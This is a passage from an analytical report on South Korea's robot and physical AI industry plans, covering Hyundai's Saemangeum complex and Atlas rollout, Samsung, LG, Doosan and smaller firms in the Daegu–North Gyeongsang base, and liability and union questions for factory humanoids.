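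Chip foundries such as TSMC also have the advantage that they can make very different chips with the same machines and the same sequence of steps, whereas a four-legged robot and a robot arm need different parts, assembly stations and tests. Hyundai and Nvidia may reduce this problem with the "robot reference platform" they plan to offer universities and start-ups. ZDNet Korea describes it as a standard set of hardware and software for developing robots. If several start-ups used the same joints, computers and cables, the foundry could buy those parts in bulk and train its staff once.

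Some customers may not want to show their designs to Hyundai. TSMC sells no chips of its own, so its customers need not worry about competing with it. Hyundai already sells robots and intends to sell many more, so a humanoid developer such as Aeirobot or Holiday Robotics would reveal its costs, suppliers and weak points to a much larger rival. A company that makes farm or hospital robots would have less to fear. Hyundai could reassure customers by running the foundry as a separate company with its own staff, but it has not announced such an arrangement.

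Hyundai has some experience of contract work. It is to build a version of its Ioniq 5 electric car in Georgia for Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs driverless taxis. Hyundai adds backup steering, brakes and power supplies so that a single fault does not leave the car out of control. But the Waymo work starts from Hyundai's own car, which makes it easier than manufacturing another company's robot from drawings.

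The parts cluster next to the foundry is for car-parts companies that want to supply robot makers. Hyundai hopes they will make motors and sensors that South Korea now imports. An electric power-steering unit has the same main components as a robot's actuator: a motor, a gear, a sensor that measures turning force and a controller. A supplier of steering units already knows how to build them cheaply and keep them working for years in heat and vibration. To make actuators, it would have to learn to build lighter units with much less play in the gear.

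Whether this becomes a good business depends on what the main plant assembles. If the plant made 30,000 humanoids a year with 56 joints each, it would need almost 1.7 million actuators, enough to interest a large car supplier, but it would need none to make simple wearable supports that use springs.

### Which robots Hyundai makes

Hyundai bought control of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2021 and now owns all of it, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker Its Own Workers Went On* (2026). Boston Dynamics unveiled the production version of its Atlas humanoid in January 2026. Atlas can lift 50 kilograms, or carry 30 kilograms for sustained work. A battery lasts about four hours, and the robot walks to a charging station to swap in a fresh one. It can work at temperatures from −20 to 40°C, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026).

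Boston Dynamics already sells two other robots. Spot, which walks on four legs, carries cameras and sensors around factories and power plants to check equipment. Stretch is an arm on a wheeled base that unloads boxes from lorries. Hyundai's Robotics Lab in South Korea has developed its own products, including the X-ble Shoulder, a wearable frame whose springs support the arms of people who work overhead, and MobED, a low four-wheeled platform that stays level on slopes and kerbs. Each has a specific use, though a much narrower one than companies plan for humanoids.

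### Atlas starts work in Georgia

Atlas will go first to Hyundai's Metaplant, a new car factory near Savannah, Georgia, where it is to start with parts sequencing in 2028. This means taking parts from separate containers and putting them on a rack in the order that workers on the assembly line need them. Different versions of a car follow one another along the line, so the rack might need a black trim panel followed by two grey ones.

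This is a sensible first job for a humanoid. The parts vary in shape and weight, and the work is tiring for people. The robot can also prepare a rack minutes before the line needs it, so it has time to pick up a dropped part. Hyundai wants Atlas to start assembling parts by 2030. Assembly is much harder, because the robot must push or screw a part into place with the right force, and a bad fit can stop the line or end up in a customer's car.

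To prepare for this work, Hyundai opened a training centre on the Georgia site, with mock car production areas. The centre began trials in June 2026 and was in full operation by September, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026). Operators control the robots remotely to show them how to do each task. In 2027 the centre is due to move into a building about ten times as large. Hyundai is also working on Atlas's AI, cameras and batteries, and on a supply chain for the robot's key parts, according to 뉴스웨이's *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* (2026).

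Boston Dynamics planned to explore other industries from 2027, including aerospace, logistics and food, but it seems to have started early with semiconductors. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported in November that Atlas was going to a semiconductor factory for real-world tests. These tests could show whether customers outside the car industry want the robot, although a trial does not guarantee a large order.

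Georgia has a practical advantage over Hyundai's Korean plants, where the union has gone on strike over the robots. Starting there also means that the first factory experience and data will come from the United States. Hyundai can use the data to train robots anywhere, but Korean parts suppliers and engineers will learn less from the data than from watching a robot work in Ulsan.

### How many robots Korea would make

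Hyundai has announced two production targets of 30,000 robots a year, and they are easy to mistake for one. They refer to separate plants.

| | United States | Saemangeum |
|---|---|---|
| Planned output | 30,000 a year | About 30,000 a year |
| Target date | 2028 | 2029, when construction is due to end |
| Robots | Atlas is the main one so far | Hyundai's own robots, including wearable ones, and robots for smaller companies |
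| First workplace | Hyundai's car plant in Georgia | Not announced |

If both plants reached their targets, South Korea would make half of Hyundai's robots by number, but its share by value would probably be much smaller. Reuters' *Hyundai Motor Group to invest $6.3 bln in AI data centre* cites the land ministry in describing the Saemangeum products as "robots including wearable ones". Hyundai promises "complete robot systems" in its announcement but does not mention Atlas when describing the plant. Blue Roof Politics does expect humanoids there, in *Hyundai Motors to Build a KRW 9t Complex in Saemangeum*, and Hyundai may well add them later.

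The target of 30,000 robots is a poor measure of how large an industry Saemangeum will have, because revenue depends heavily on the mix of robots the plant makes. Thirty thousand humanoids at 150 million won each, the price in the government's budget, would bring in 4.5 trillion won a year. The same number of wearable supports at 5 million won each would bring in 150 billion won.

Demand is also uncertain. Hyundai wants to put about 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia factories worldwide over the next few years. The American plant could make that many in ten months if it made nothing else. To keep both plants busy, Hyundai would need to sell tens of thousands of robots a year to other companies. South Korea installs only about 30,000 industrial robots a year. Saemangeum is likely to run well below capacity at first unless wearable robots sell in large numbers.

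South Korea could still earn a good deal from Atlas robots assembled in the United States, because Hyundai Mobis is to supply their actuators. If Mobis makes the actuators in South Korea, more than half of the spending on Atlas's materials could go to Korean factories, based on the company's estimate of actuator costs. But American tariffs, or a wish to have parts close to the assembly line, could push Mobis to make them in the United States. Where the actuators are made may matter more to Korean industry than where the robots are assembled.

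### The data centre comes first

Hyundai's data centre is much further along than its robot plant. In October 2025, the group agreed with Nvidia and the science ministry to build up physical AI in South Korea, using 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Hyundai put the investment under that agreement at about $3 billion. The Saemangeum data centre is also to have 50,000 processors, so the investment in it probably overlaps with the $3 billion, and the two sums should not be added together.

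On 8 June 2026 the group and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced plans to work together on the "Saemangeum AI Valley". Huang compared it to Silicon Valley and argued that South Korea would need an AI data centre to make robots. Reports of the visit mention no new money from Nvidia. Nvidia's clearest role is to sell processors to Hyundai, so its enthusiasm is not strong evidence that the robot business will succeed.

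In August Hyundai said it had chosen a site for a 500-megawatt data centre and would develop its own foundation models for robots and self-driving cars. It prefers to buy other companies' AI for office tasks such as drafting documents, according to *현대차, AI 직접 만든다⋯새만금 500MW 데이터센터에 엔비디아 GPU 확보* (설, 2026).

The firmest commitment came on 30 October, when five group companies (Hyundai Motor, Kia, Hyundai Mobis, Hyundai Engineering & Construction and the IT company Hyundai AutoEver) made a final decision to invest in the data centre. 송 (2026) reported in *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 내년 착공…9조원 투자 속도* that construction would start in March 2027 and regular service in early 2030. Under the February schedule, the building was to be finished in 2029, so the new date may include time for installing and testing equipment, or it may reflect a small delay.

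Hyundai planned to set up two project companies in November. One would build the building and its power and cooling systems, and the other would obtain the processors and provide computing to users. The split makes financial sense because lenders will want different terms for a building, which can last for decades, than for processors, which lose much of their value within a few years. Hyundai does not appear to have announced by early December that it had created either company. It was still discussing finance with the state-owned Korea Development Bank and other lenders, and had applied for a building permit that it hoped to get by the end of the year.

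The October decision does not cover the 400 billion won for the robot plant. Shin Seung-kyu, the vice president in charge of the project, said the data centre would come first because Hyundai needed to collect and learn from large amounts of data to develop its own technology. This makes sense for self-driving cars, which produce huge amounts of video. The centre is to train driving software around the clock, including on simulated storms and sudden obstacles, and to run virtual crash tests and aerodynamic calculations for new cars.

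Robots need much less computing, at least for now. Using all of the Saemangeum processors at once, Hyundai could in theory train a robot model like Nvidia's GR00T N1 in about an hour, and a world model on the scale of Cosmos in less than three weeks. Hyundai will want to train many versions and test them in simulated factories, which takes far longer than one training run. But most of the 5.8 trillion won is better understood as spending on cars and general computing than on robots.

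The centre will also open too late for Atlas's first job. Atlas is due to start sequencing parts in 2028 and to be assembling them by 2030, so Hyundai and its partner Google DeepMind will have to develop the early models on other computers.

### Land and power

Saemangeum has plenty of room. It covers 409 square kilometres, including its lake, and is about two-thirds the size of Seoul. Hyundai's site takes up 1.12 square kilometres, less than 0.3% of Saemangeum's area. The land is flat, the port of Gunsan is close by, and few neighbours are likely to object to a data centre. A long lease from the state would also mean Hyundai did not have to buy the site.

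Hyundai's other main reason for choosing the site is renewable energy. In September it set up a company to build 200 megawatts of solar power, and it wants a gigawatt by 2035. The average output to compare with the data centre's demand is much lower, because solar farms reach full output only in strong sun. Korean solar farms average about 15% of their capacity over a year, so 200 megawatts of panels yield about 30 megawatts on average and a gigawatt about 150.

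Fifty thousand Blackwell processors need roughly 100 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The hydrogen plant can use another 200 megawatts at full power. Together they would need about twice the average output of Hyundai's solar farms in 2035, and ten times the average output of the first 200 megawatts of solar capacity. If the data centre used all 500 megawatts of its site, the shortfall would be larger. Hyundai describes the solar farms in its announcement as a source of "baseload" power, meaning power available at all hours. To provide that, they would need very large batteries or a strong connection to the national grid. The hydrogen plant is more flexible, since it could run mainly when the sun is out.

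Assembling robots takes little electricity by comparison, so cheap power is a weak reason to put the robot plant at Saemangeum. The plant does not need to be next to the data centre either, because recordings and AI models can be sent by cable. The best reasons to build it there are the land, government support and the suppliers that may follow.

### Public money around the site

Public bodies also have plans near Hyundai's site, most of them at an early stage. On 29 October the Saemangeum Development and Investment Agency, which manages the area for the government, invited bids for a first study of a physical AI support facility. The study, with a budget of 110 million won (about $72,000), will examine what the facility should do and how it could fit into the new waterfront town. The agency hopes to develop a wider physical AI hub there by 2035, 박 reported, so local companies are unlikely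 to be able to use it soon.

Jeonbuk wants much more. On 4 November the province presented five projects worth 1.3 trillion won at the National Assembly and asked the government to include them in the 2027 budget. 아이뉴스24's *전북, 피지컬AI·로봇산업 국가거점 조성 '시동'* (2026) lists them:

- a development centre for advanced memory chips
- a national cluster for autonomous flying robots
- a "robot farm factory" at Saemangeum to build, train and test agricultural robots
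- support for start-ups in the robot industry
- a national test centre for logistics robots that work together

This was only a request. The Assembly passed the budget four weeks later, and the published list of increases that the main parties agreed on does not include the five projects. A ministry's budget could still include some money for them. The memory-chip centre would do little for robots directly, but the farm robots suit Jeonbuk well, because the province is a major farming region and also makes tractors and lorries. A foundry at Saemangeum could build such robots for small companies that would struggle to enter the crowded humanoid market.

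The province also has older projects. In February, Smart City Korea's *AIRobot demonstration·manpower·Building a core infrastructure encompassing regulatory innovation* (2026) described a 1 trillion won programme of test sites, including one at Saemangeum for unmanned marine robots. The programme centres on the planned metafactory in Wanju, so it overlaps with the science ministry's work in Jeonbuk and is not additional funding for Hyundai's complex.

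### Will engineers and customers come?

Most South Korean AI engineers live in or near Seoul, and many will not want to move to reclaimed land two or three hours away. An industry official told Asia Business Daily in June that robot companies would find it hard to move production to the provinces because skilled people and infrastructure were concentrated around the capital. The official thought the south-west's available land could give it an advantage in data centres.

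A data centre needs few people on site, and its users can work from Seoul, but a robot plant needs engineers beside the line to find out why a gripper keeps jamming. If the plant is also a foundry, its customers' designers need to be there when the first robots fail their tests. Hyundai has said it will set up a Robot Application Center in South Korea to train and check robots before delivery, but has not named a location. If the centre goes to the Seoul area, Saemangeum could become mainly an assembly site.

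The region has people with factory experience. Hyundai Heavy Industries stopped work at its Gunsan shipyard in 2017 and General Motors closed its car plant there in 2018, leaving former workers and suppliers in the area. Hyundai Motor also makes buses and lorries in nearby Wanju. Assemblers and technicians should be easier to find than AI researchers, though many of those who lost their jobs have since moved away or retired.

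Saemangeum's distance from customers matters more for repairs than for delivery. Ulsan, where Hyundai has its biggest car plant and HD Hyundai its biggest shipyard, is about 240 kilometres away on the opposite coast. A lorry can deliver robots there in a few hours, at a trivial cost for machines worth 150 million won each. But if a robot stops a production line in Ulsan, managers will want a technician within the hour, so Hyundai will need service teams near its customers wherever it builds the robots.

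### Earlier promises at Saemangeum

The government began reclaiming Saemangeum in 1991 and has spent much of the time since then trying to attract companies there. Other large investments had been promised at the site before Hyundai's project, which Blue Roof Politics calls the largest there so far.

In 2011 Samsung signed a memorandum with the government and the province to invest 7.6 trillion won in a green energy complex at Saemangeum, with construction to begin in 2021. It dropped the plan in 2016. In 2020 a group of SK companies agreed to invest about 2 trillion won in data centres and a start-up complex in return for the right to develop 200 megawatts of floating solar power. The solar project lacked a grid connection, and by 2025 SK had not begun building the data centres.

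Battery companies came next. LG화학's *새만금서 양극재 핵심원료 만든다...1.2조원 투자해 전구체 공장 건설* (2023) announced a 1.2 trillion won plant for battery materials with the Chinese company Huayou Cobalt. Construction was to start that year, and the plant was to reach half its final capacity by 2026. Demand for electric cars then grew more slowly than battery makers had expected, which made many such plans less attractive.

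The government's own projects at Saemangeum have also had trouble. The 2023 World Scout Jamboree there became notorious for heat, poor sanitation and bad planning. Hyundai counts a future airport among the site's advantages, but in September 2025 a Seoul court cancelled the government's basic plan for it, partly because of the risk of bird strikes. The government appealed. A robot plant can operate without an airport, but visiting engineers and foreign customers would find it harder to reach.

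SK's experience is the most useful comparison because SK also combined a data centre with solar power. Hyundai has gone further than Samsung did: it has a solar company, a local office and a start date less than four months away, and five of its companies have decided to invest. It also needs the computing power for its own cars, so the data centre does not depend on finding outside tenants. The robot plant is more at risk of delay because Hyundai could postpone it without harming the rest of the complex, and by 2028 Hyundai will have another plant in the United States that can make as many robots as it is likely to sell at first.

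## Samsung, Doosan, LG and the Daegu–North Gyeongsang robot base

The plan's second robot production base covers the south-eastern city of Daegu and the surrounding province of North Gyeongsang. Unlike Saemangeum, the region already has robot makers, parts suppliers and large electronics plants. Samsung has announced a humanoid production line in the city of Gumi, but has not said what it will cost or when it will open. Doosan and LG pledged trillions of won to the south-east in July 2026, though not for robots.

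### Where the base is

Some English summaries of the June plan mistakenly place this base in South Gyeongsang. 류 uses the Korean name Daegyeong, which combines Daegu and Gyeongbuk (North Gyeongsang). The mistake may come from Yeongnam, the name for the whole south-east, including Daegu, Busan, Ulsan and both Gyeongsang provinces. South Gyeongsang also has its own factory AI project under the science ministry.

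Many of the factories that could use the robots are outside the base. President Lee said in July that Yeongnam, the southeastern region that includes the base, accounts for 80% of the country's shipbuilding and 44% of its car production, according to Asia Business Daily (2026). But the biggest car plant is in Ulsan, and the biggest shipyards are there and on Geoje island in South Gyeongsang. Daegu and North Gyeongsang mainly produce car parts, steel and electronics. A company could build a shipyard robot in Daegu, but would have to test it in a yard roughly 100 kilometres away.

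On 30 September the industry ministry designated Daegu, Gumi and Pohang as a specialised complex for robots and humanoids. 이데일리's *구미 국가산단 1~5단지, 휴머노이드 제조거점으로…로봇 특화단지 지정* (2026) reports that the complex includes all five of Gumi's national industrial estates. Companies in such a complex can get faster permits and help with roads, power and water. Samsung had asked for this status in July, when Gumi had already applied for it.

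Twelve leading companies in Daegu plan to invest about 2.2 trillion won in the medium to long term, according to 이데일리's *자동차·기계 부품에서 휴머노이드로* (2026). The city wants the money to go to research and production that would help makers of car and machine parts enter robotics. The total adds up separate company plans, and some of it may pay for ordinary factory equipment.

### The robot test field

The June plan promised a place to test industrial robots for nearby car, shipbuilding and electronics plants. This site will most likely build on the National Robot Test Field in Dalseong, on the outskirts of Daegu. The previous government announced the test field in March 2024, with a budget of 199.8 billion won and a site of about 165,000 square metres, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daegu to Become K-Robot Mecca... Establishing 'National Robot Test Field'* (2024). The Korea Institute for Robot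 Industry Advancement (KIRIA), a state body in Daegu, runs the project and planned to complete it in 2028. The government does not appear to have announced a separate budget for testing industrial robots.

KIRIA originally designed the site with copies of warehouses, shops and streets, mainly for service robots such as delivery machines. Factory robots need different surroundings. The table gives examples of tests that would suit the three industries.

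| Industry | Main plants nearby | Example of a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Hyundai Motor in Ulsan, parts makers around Daegu | Picking up parts of different shapes and placing them at the speed of the line |
| Shipbuilding | HD Hyundai in Ulsan, Samsung Heavy Industries and Hanwha Ocean on Geoje | Welding an uneven seam inside a cramped hull section |
| Electronics | Samsung Electronics and LG Innotek in Gumi | Plugging in a soft cable without bending the pins |

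A test site is valuable because proving that a robot is reliable takes a long time. A factory might accept one failure per 40-hour working week, which at one part a minute is one in 2,400 attempts. To be 95% confident that a robot is at least that reliable, engineers would need to see about 7,200 attempts in a row without a failure, which would take five days and nights at the same pace. Few factory managers would give up part of a production line for that long to help a start-up, and the engineers would have to repeat the test after every major software change.

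Daegu is also to get a safety certification centre for humanoids, with 18.6 billion won in funding by 2030. The centre will test robots' movements, AI and cybersecurity, and work with the test field so that companies can develop, try out and certify a robot in one region, according to 이데일리's *대구에 ‘휴머노이드 로봇 안전인증센터’…2030년까지 186억원 투입* (2026). Tests might check whether a humanoid falls towards a person when pushed, or whether an outsider can take control of it over a wireless network.

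The industry ministry chose Daegu for the centre in April 2026, and the first year's work formally began on 24 July (윤, 2026, *대구시, 국내 최초 '휴머노이드 로봇 안전인증센터' 구축 본격화*). The government had therefore committed to both sites, worth a combined 218 billion won, before it announced the Three Mega-Projects.

The government wants the first industrial humanoids on sale in 2028. If the test field opens on time, developers will have a few months at most to use it before those robots reach customers, so they will have to do most of their early testing in laboratories or in the factories that host the M.AX pilots.

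### Samsung's humanoid line in Gumi

Samsung included the Gumi line in its disclosure to investors on 29 June. The disclosure gives no amount or opening date for the line and no date for a board decision. Samsung also warned investors that the whole plan, which runs to 2040, may change with market conditions.

At a government briefing on Yeongnam on 3 July, Samsung Electronics' chief executive, Roh Tae-moon, said his company and Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, would invest a total of 19 trillion won in Gumi. The money is for production lines for humanoids and other physical AI, and for an AI data centre (Kong, 2026, *Samsung’s Noh Tae-moon*).

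Samsung's 19 trillion won should not all be counted as investment in robots, because most of it could go to the data centre. Hyundai's data centre at Saemangeum will cost 14.5 times as much as its robot plant there. If Samsung split its money the same way, its humanoid line would get about 1.2 trillion won, three times the cost of Hyundai's robot plant. Samsung may choose a very different split.

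The humanoid line was new in June, but Samsung SDS had already been planning a data centre in Gumi. The July briefing did not increase Samsung's total. The 19 trillion won is part of the 60 trillion won for Yeongnam that the broker Yuanta Securities had listed in a report on 30 June, according to Park (2026) in *Government Launches AI Mega-Project… “Expanding Beyond Semiconductors to Power and Robotics”*.

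The rest of the 60 trillion won is for batteries in Ulsan, electronic components in Busan and shipbuilding on Geoje. Samsung SDI, the group's battery company, wants to use the Ulsan plant to make solid-state batteries for humanoids and electric cars. These replace the flammable liquid in an ordinary lithium battery with a solid, and can store more energy in the same space. That would help humanoids, which have little room for a battery and often run for only a few hours. Samsung SDI aims to start mass production in 2027. The 16 trillion won for Ulsan also covers batteries for power grids, and humanoids will use only a tiny share of the output for years.

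Gumi is a reasonable place for the line because Samsung already makes smartphones there, and its workers know how to assemble cameras, circuit boards and small connectors in large numbers. A humanoid also needs strong gears and a rigid frame, which are closer to the work of the machinery companies in Daegu. Gumi set up a task force of about 70 people to follow up the investment, according to Kim (2026) in *Gumi City Puts All-Out Effort Into Emerging as a New Industrial Hub*.

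Gumi has little experience with robot projects on this scale. Asia Business Daily's *Gumi City Reshapes Industrial Landscape* lists a 12.3 billion won project for mobile robots from 2023 to 2025 and a 1.5 billion won programme to help robot companies develop technology and sell abroad. Together they amount to less than 0.1% of Samsung's pledge.

On 21 July Samsung created an office called Robotics eXperience, which reports to Roh and brings together robot teams from across the company, according to 김 (2026), in *삼성전자, 대표 직속 '로봇 사업 조직' 신설*. 이 (2026) reports in *분산된 로봇 역량 결집* that Samsung is expected to prove its robots in the group's own factories, then sell them to other businesses and finally to consumers. The company is also working on a data factory, a world model and actuators, according to 宋 (2026), in *三星电子人形机器人布局曝光*.

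Starting with its own factories gives Samsung quick access to real work and training data. But managers in the same group may accept a robot that an outside manufacturer would reject as too slow or expensive. A repeat order from another company would be better evidence that the robots are worth buying.

### Rainbow Robotics

Samsung's most definite investment in humanoids is its stake in Rainbow Robotics. Samsung bought 14.7% of the company in 2023 for about 87 billion won. At the end of 2024 it used an option to raise its stake to 35%, for about 267 billion won, and became the largest shareholder. It had therefore spent roughly 354 billion won on Rainbow before the June plan, nearly as much as Hyundai intends to spend on its robot plant at Saemangeum.

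Rainbow grew out of the KAIST laboratory that built HUBO, South Korea's first walking humanoid. Its main product for this market is the two-armed RB-Y1, which Korean newspapers often call a humanoid although it has a wheeled base instead of legs.

According to 宋, Samsung confirmed in August that Rainbow was developing its own humanoid. The group therefore has two humanoid programmes, which gives it a fallback if one design fails, but the two teams may duplicate work and compete for the same customers.

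In June Rainbow moved its head office to Sejong, in central South Korea, and opened a factory there. The site combines research, management and production of collaborative robots, two-armed robots and humanoids, according to *실증 현장 찾아 지방으로…로봇기업, R&D·생산 거점 재편* (설, 2026). Sejong is about 100 kilometres from Gumi and outside both of the plan's production bases. Samsung has not explained how the two plants will divide the work. The Gumi plant could make Samsung's own design, or take over production of Rainbow's robots once orders exceed Sejong's capacity.

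Rainbow is still a small company. Its sales more than doubled to 9.06 billion won in the first quarter of 2026, according to *삼성·LG 제조 자동화 속도* (박, 2026). That is the price of only about 60 humanoids at the government's budget price of 150 million won each. Making and selling 1,000 a year at that price would bring in about four times Rainbow's annualized first-quarter sales.

The most promising outside customer is Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, which was testing the RB-Y1's reliability and efficiency in its warehouses by mid-June. 이 (2026), in *삼성 휴머노이드 로봇, 쿠팡 물류센터서 일한다*, expected a large order if the robot passed. Coupang does not appear to have announced one by early December.

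### HD Hyundai Robotics

HD Hyundai Robotics belongs to HD Hyundai, a shipbuilding and machinery group. HD Hyundai and Hyundai Motor Group both came out of the Hyundai conglomerate, which broke up in the early 2000s, but they are separate groups. Hyundai Motor's 9 trillion won at Saemangeum therefore does not include HD Hyundai Robotics' investments.

The company makes conventional industrial robot arms that weld and paint cars and move sheets of display glass. Its head office is in Dalseong, the same district as the test field. According to Asia Business Daily, shortly before the June briefing the company was considering new investments, including an expansion of its Daegu plant, but it named no amount or date. Its arms already have buyers, so it would not need the June plan to justify a bigger plant.

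HD Hyundai Robotics can also sell to its sister companies' shipyards. In May 2025 HD Hyundai agreed with Persona AI, an American start-up, to develop a humanoid welding robot for shipyards. They aimed to have a prototype by the end of 2026 and to start using the robot in 2027. A humanoid could climb into parts of a hull that a robot on rails cannot reach. HD Hyundai Robotics knows how to program welding arms, and the shipyards can supply difficult seams to practise on. Few other Korean developers belong to a group that includes a robot maker, welders and a customer for the robots.

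### Doosan Robotics

Doosan Robotics makes collaborative robots, or cobots, which are light arms that can work near people because they slow down or stop when they touch something. Customers use them to load machines, stack boxes and fry chicken. The company raised about 421 billion won when it listed its shares in 2023, so it had money for new products before the June plan.

In July, Doosan pledged to invest 5.1 trillion won in small nuclear reactors and similar projects in Yeongnam, according to Say Hi Korean's *삼성·한화·현대차, 영남권 피지컬 AI·우주항공·AI 데이터센터에 312조 원 투자* (2026). The vice chairman of its energy company represented the group at the signing, according to Financial News' *President Lee on "Southern Coast Aerospace Industry Belt* (2026). Doosan Robotics, which makes its robots in Suwon, near Seoul, has announced neither a sum for robots under the plan nor a factory in Yeongnam.

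Doosan Robotics is also the company that depends least on Korean factories. It has earned more than half of its revenue abroad, and Asia Business Daily reported in June that Doosan was concentrating on North America and Europe. In 2025 it bought most of ONExia, a Pennsylvania company that builds complete automation systems around robot arms. This strategy makes sense because American and European manufacturers pay high wages and many have few robots. However, it does little to advance the government's goal of filling Korean factories with new machines.

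### LG Electronics

In July, LG pledged to spend 9.4 trillion won on package substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of a device. The pledge is larger than Doosan's and, like Doosan's, is unrelated to robots. LG Innotek's president signed the agreement. LG Electronics has not published a separate total for its robot business.

LG already had several robot projects before the June plan:

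- CLOiD, a home robot with two arms on a wheeled base, which LG unveiled in January 2026
- Axium, its own brand of actuators
- the data factory in southern Seoul
- Bear Robotics, an American subsidiary whose robots carry food in restaurants
- Robostar, an industrial robot maker in which LG Electronics is a major shareholder

CLOiD uses Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer designed to run AI inside a robot, according to *'호남 반도체 클러스터'에 피지컬 AI도 탄력…현대차·LG·두산, 밸류체인 구축 박차* (남, 2026). Other LG companies can supply cameras, batteries and communications, so LG controls much of the hardware but relies on Nvidia for the computer.

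A home robot like LG's CLOiD is a difficult first product because every kitchen is different, and families will pay less for a machine that folds towels than factories will for one that replaces a night shift. Axium, LG's actuator line, may become a useful business sooner. LG makes millions of motors a year for washing machines and other appliances, and it can sell actuators to other robot makers even if CLOiD fails. Those actuators would still need the precision and long life that robot joints require.

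Robostar already sells to factories, and its sales rose 78% to 25.1 billion won in the first quarter, nearly three times Rainbow's sales. 박 attributes both companies' growth to orders from LG and Samsung plants. Most of Robostar's machines are conventional arms and transfer robots, not humanoids.

### Smaller companies

The organisers of the June briefing invited Aeirobot (에이로봇), the humanoid company that is to try welding in shipyards under M.AX, and Robotis, which makes actuators. An English article about the briefing spells Aeirobot as "Arobot", but names Eom Yoon-seol, who runs Aeirobot, as its chief executive. It lists another guest as "DIME Research", which is almost certainly DAIM Research, founded by the KAIST professor Jang Young-jae to sell factory control software.

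Aeirobot has announced no investment of its own under the plan. As a start-up, it needs customers and outside money before it can build a large factory, so its shipyard trial matters more than a pledge would. If the robot's welds pass inspection, HD Hyundai and Samsung Heavy Industries could each use many of the robots. But HD Hyundai's project with Persona AI may compete for the same work.

RLWRLD, a two-year-old start-up that makes AI models for robots, featured prominently at the briefing. Its chief executive, Ryu Jung-hee, said there that its open model, RLDX-1, had beaten Nvidia's on several benchmarks, according to 설. The company has also shown a humanoid using the model to sort goods without remote control. A good open model from a Korean company would help small robot makers, because the government's general-purpose model is not due until 2029.

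Of the region's smaller companies, Neuromeka, which makes cobots, has the clearest factory plan. It plans to build a head office and factory in Pohang, with construction due to start in the third quarter of 2026 and finish in June 2028. It wants to turn the site into a robot foundry, which would compete with Hyundai's at Saemangeum and could open a year earlier. Neuromeka already assembles robots in Pohang and runs finished ones for 48 hours to check their performance. Posco Future M and EcoPro own battery-material plants nearby, so Neuromeka can test robots with real customers without waiting for the test field in Daegu.

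Other regions are competing for the same companies. In April South Jeolla signed an agreement with Rainbow, Doosan Robotics, Neuromeka and others to use its shipyards, energy plants and farms as test sites. None of the companies promised to build a factory there. Robot companies can test in several provinces while keeping their software and sales staff near Seoul, so an agreement with a local government may bring few permanent jobs.

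### Who is buying the robots

| Company | Main robots | Main robot site | Sum announced for robots under the plan | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | Humanoids | Gumi | None separately; 19 trillion won includes a data centre | New in June 2026, no opening date |
| Rainbow Robotics | Two-armed robots, cobots | Sejong | None | Factory opened in June 2026 |
| HD Hyundai Robotics | Industrial arms | Daegu | None | Considering expansion before the briefing |
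| Doosan Robotics | Cobots | Suwon | None | Existing business |
| LG Electronics | Home robots, actuators | Seoul data factory | None | Projects began before June 2026 |
| Aeirobot | Humanoids | None announced under the plan | None | Shipyard trial began before June 2026 |
| Neuromeka | Cobots, industrial arms | Pohang | None | New factory due in June 2028 |

Rainbow and Robostar are growing because of sales to factories in their own groups, and Doosan Robotics sells mostly abroad. Independent Korean manufacturers, which the government most wants to persuade, are much less prominent among the three companies' customers. The recent growth of Rainbow and Robostar cannot be a result of the June plan, because the figures cover January to March.

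None of these companies appears to have announced a large order from a Korean factory as a result of the June plan. So far the region has gained a legal designation, a task force and a training scheme. Daegu and North Gyeongsang launched the scheme in October and aim to train 3,000 people in physical AI, according to *대구·경북, 성장엔진 산업 이끌어갈 '피지컬 AI' 인재 3천명 공동 양성* (윤, 2026). Five months is too short to expect much more, since a manufacturer may test a new robot for longer than that before buying it.

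The state could soon be a bigger customer than the groups' own factories. The government has budgeted 310 billion won for AI robots in public bodies in 2027, more than twice the roughly 137 billion won of products that Rainbow and Robostar together would sell in a year at their first-quarter rate. In June, KIRIA, which is to run the plan's support for robot companies, was considering separate programmes for humanoids and public-service robots. With this public money available, robot makers may design their next machines for patrols and rescues before they develop the faster, cheaper robots that factories need.

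## Legal rules and union consent for factory robots

Before Korean factories can use humanoids widely, companies need to know who pays when a robot that makes its own decisions hurts somebody. By December 2026 the law still left much of that question open. Large unionised plants also need their workers' cooperation. Hyundai Motor's workers had by then ended a summer of strikes with a deal that accepts robots in principle but does not settle how many may enter Korean plants or when.

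The law applies to every factory, but union consent matters mainly at big manufacturers. Only about 13% of South Korean employees belong to a union, and almost none do at firms with fewer than 30 workers.

### When a humanoid injures a worker

Suppose a humanoid robot carries trays in a car-parts factory. One company built the robot, a second developed its AI model, and a third leases the robot to the factory and maintains it. The factory has removed a safety fence so the robot can share an aisle with people. Two weeks after a software update, the robot fails to recognise a worker crouching behind a rack, turns round and breaks the worker's arm.

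State accident insurance covers an injured worker's treatment and 70% of average wages during recovery, regardless of who was at fault. The worker can then sue for losses the insurance doesn't cover, and the insurer can try to recover its money from any outside company that caused the accident. It is harder to determine which company ultimately pays.

| Company | Main legal basis | Likely defence |
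|---|---|---|
| Factory (the employer) | Occupational Safety and Health Act | It followed the maker's instructions |
| Robot maker | Product Liability Act | The hardware worked, and the update or the missing fence caused the accident |
| Model developer | Negligence under the Civil Act | The maker chose the model and should have tested it in the robot |
| Leasing company (the operator) | Negligence under the Civil Act | It maintained the robot properly and could not predict the model's mistake |

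The factory is in a weak position because it removed the fence. Safety rules under the Occupational Safety and Health Act require a fence at least 1.8 metres high around any robot that could injure people. The labour minister can waive this requirement if the robot meets a recognised Korean or international safety standard. The waiver works for collaborative arms, which stop when they touch someone. But a walking humanoid may fall over if its power is cut, possibly onto the person it has just touched. In 2025, international experts were still drafting a standard for robots that have to balance.

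An employer that neglects the required precautions risks up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. If the worker had died, a chief executive who had neglected safety management could also have faced at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act.

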